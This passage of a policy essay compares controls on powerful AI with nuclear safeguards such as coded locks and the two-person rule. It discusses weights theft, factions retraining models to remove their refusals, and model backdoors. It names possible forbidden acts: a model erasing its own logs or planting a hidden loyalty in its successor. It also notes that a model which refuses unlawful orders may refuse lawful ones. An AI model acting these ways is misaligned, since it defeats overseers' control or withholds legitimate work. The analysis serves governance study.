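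Davidson and colleagues also want models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Such models would be the nearest replacement for the civil servants who refused to work for Kapp. Their refusals would protect a government only if the faction could not retrain them, and anyone who holds the weights can do that with little work. This protection therefore depends on the separation of access.

### What nuclear weapons can teach

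The American military has kept nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands for decades with coded locks and a two-person rule. The locks, called permissive action links, are built into the weapons, and many versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon or to launch one alone. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and normally two officers in a second centre must do the same before the missiles launch.

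A lock works only if the people who use it want it to. The former launch officer Bruce Blair claimed that the Air Force kept the Minuteman missile codes set to eight zeros until 1977 because it worried that a lock might delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Staff on an AI project who found a multi-key rule too slow would be similarly tempted to bypass it.

Neither device restrains the person at the top. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, and the two officers with the keys can confirm only that the order is genuine. Nuclear practice is therefore a good guide to stopping a rogue colonel but is of little help in stopping a president who orders something unlawful. Presidents have sometimes delegated launch authority to commanders, and Harris and Harris suggest that an AI project should likewise decide in advance which narrow decisions operators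 can make on their own.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement includes no way to check compliance. It also offers no protection against a domestic faction, because control by a coup leader would still be human control.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails most clearly on theft, because a thief can copy an AI model without removing the original. A permissive action link is a lock built into a bomb, so it still protects the bomb after a theft. A copy of a model's weights comes without the keys, logs and guards that protected the original. Inspectors can find out that a warhead is missing by counting, but a count would not reveal that a model had been copied. Developers also replace models within months, and each new one needs a fresh search for backdoors, whereas a warhead design can stay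 in service for decades after its tests.

An AI model can also be given a much wider range of orders than a nuclear weapon. Harris and Harris observe that the operator of a nuclear weapon has few choices, roughly where to aim it and whether to launch. A user can ask a model for anything in ordinary language. An authentication code can prove who sent a request, but someone still has to judge whether the request is allowed.

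AI is easier to guard than a nuclear warhead in one respect. A thief who got past a warhead's lock could set it off anywhere, but a faction that wanted millions of AI workers would need a huge computing cluster and the electricity to run it. A utility company loyal to the government could cut the power, unless the site had its own turbines.

### Safeguards that work against each other

Secrecy protects the weights but weakens oversight. Every judge, legislator or inspector who can read the logs is another person whom a foreign service could bribe or deceive. Excluding them leaves a small group that nobody oversees. Harris and Harris want as much openness as possible but accept that the controlling group has to stay small. A compromise would give a few cleared outsiders full access and publish only their general findings. The secret court that has handled foreign intelligence surveillance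 in the United States since 1978 shows that judges can work with such material, but it usually hears only the government's side, which can weaken its oversight.

Staff who want to raise a warning need protection too. American law protects a contractor who reports a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that an engineer could always prove such a danger in time, because experts disagree so much about AI risks. She suggests considering whether a reasonable belief in the danger should be enough. That standard would encourage more real warnings, but also more false ones that reveal secrets.

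A model that refuses unlawful orders can also refuse lawful ones. Lawyers often disagree about what is legal in war, and the two American courts that examined Anthropic's case reached opposite views of the same events. A model in a sealed data centre has even less information than they do, because everything it receives about the world comes from its operators. After a disputed election, each side could tell it that the other was plotting a coup. Trained limits might stop a usurper, but the D.C. Circuit accepted something close to them as grounds for excluding a supplier.

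A short list of forbidden acts would reduce the conflict between keeping a military AI model usable and having it refuse unlawful orders. The model could refuse to erase its own logs, to plant a hidden loyalty in its successor, or to help keep a legislature from meeting. No honest commander needs these acts in a battle. The model could obey other doubtful orders and alert an inspector, which would keep the system usable, but some unlawful orders would be carried out.

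A government has to choose between one very secure project and several that check one another. Having several makes it more likely that a foreign power will steal the weights from at least one, but less likely that a faction will capture them all. Suppose that each project has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights to a foreign power and a 10 per cent chance of falling to a faction, independently of the others. With three projects, the chance that at least one loses its weights rises to 27 per cent, but the chance that a faction captures all three falls to 0.1 per cent. The protection against a faction is weaker if all three rent the same data centre, use the same training data or answer to the same official.
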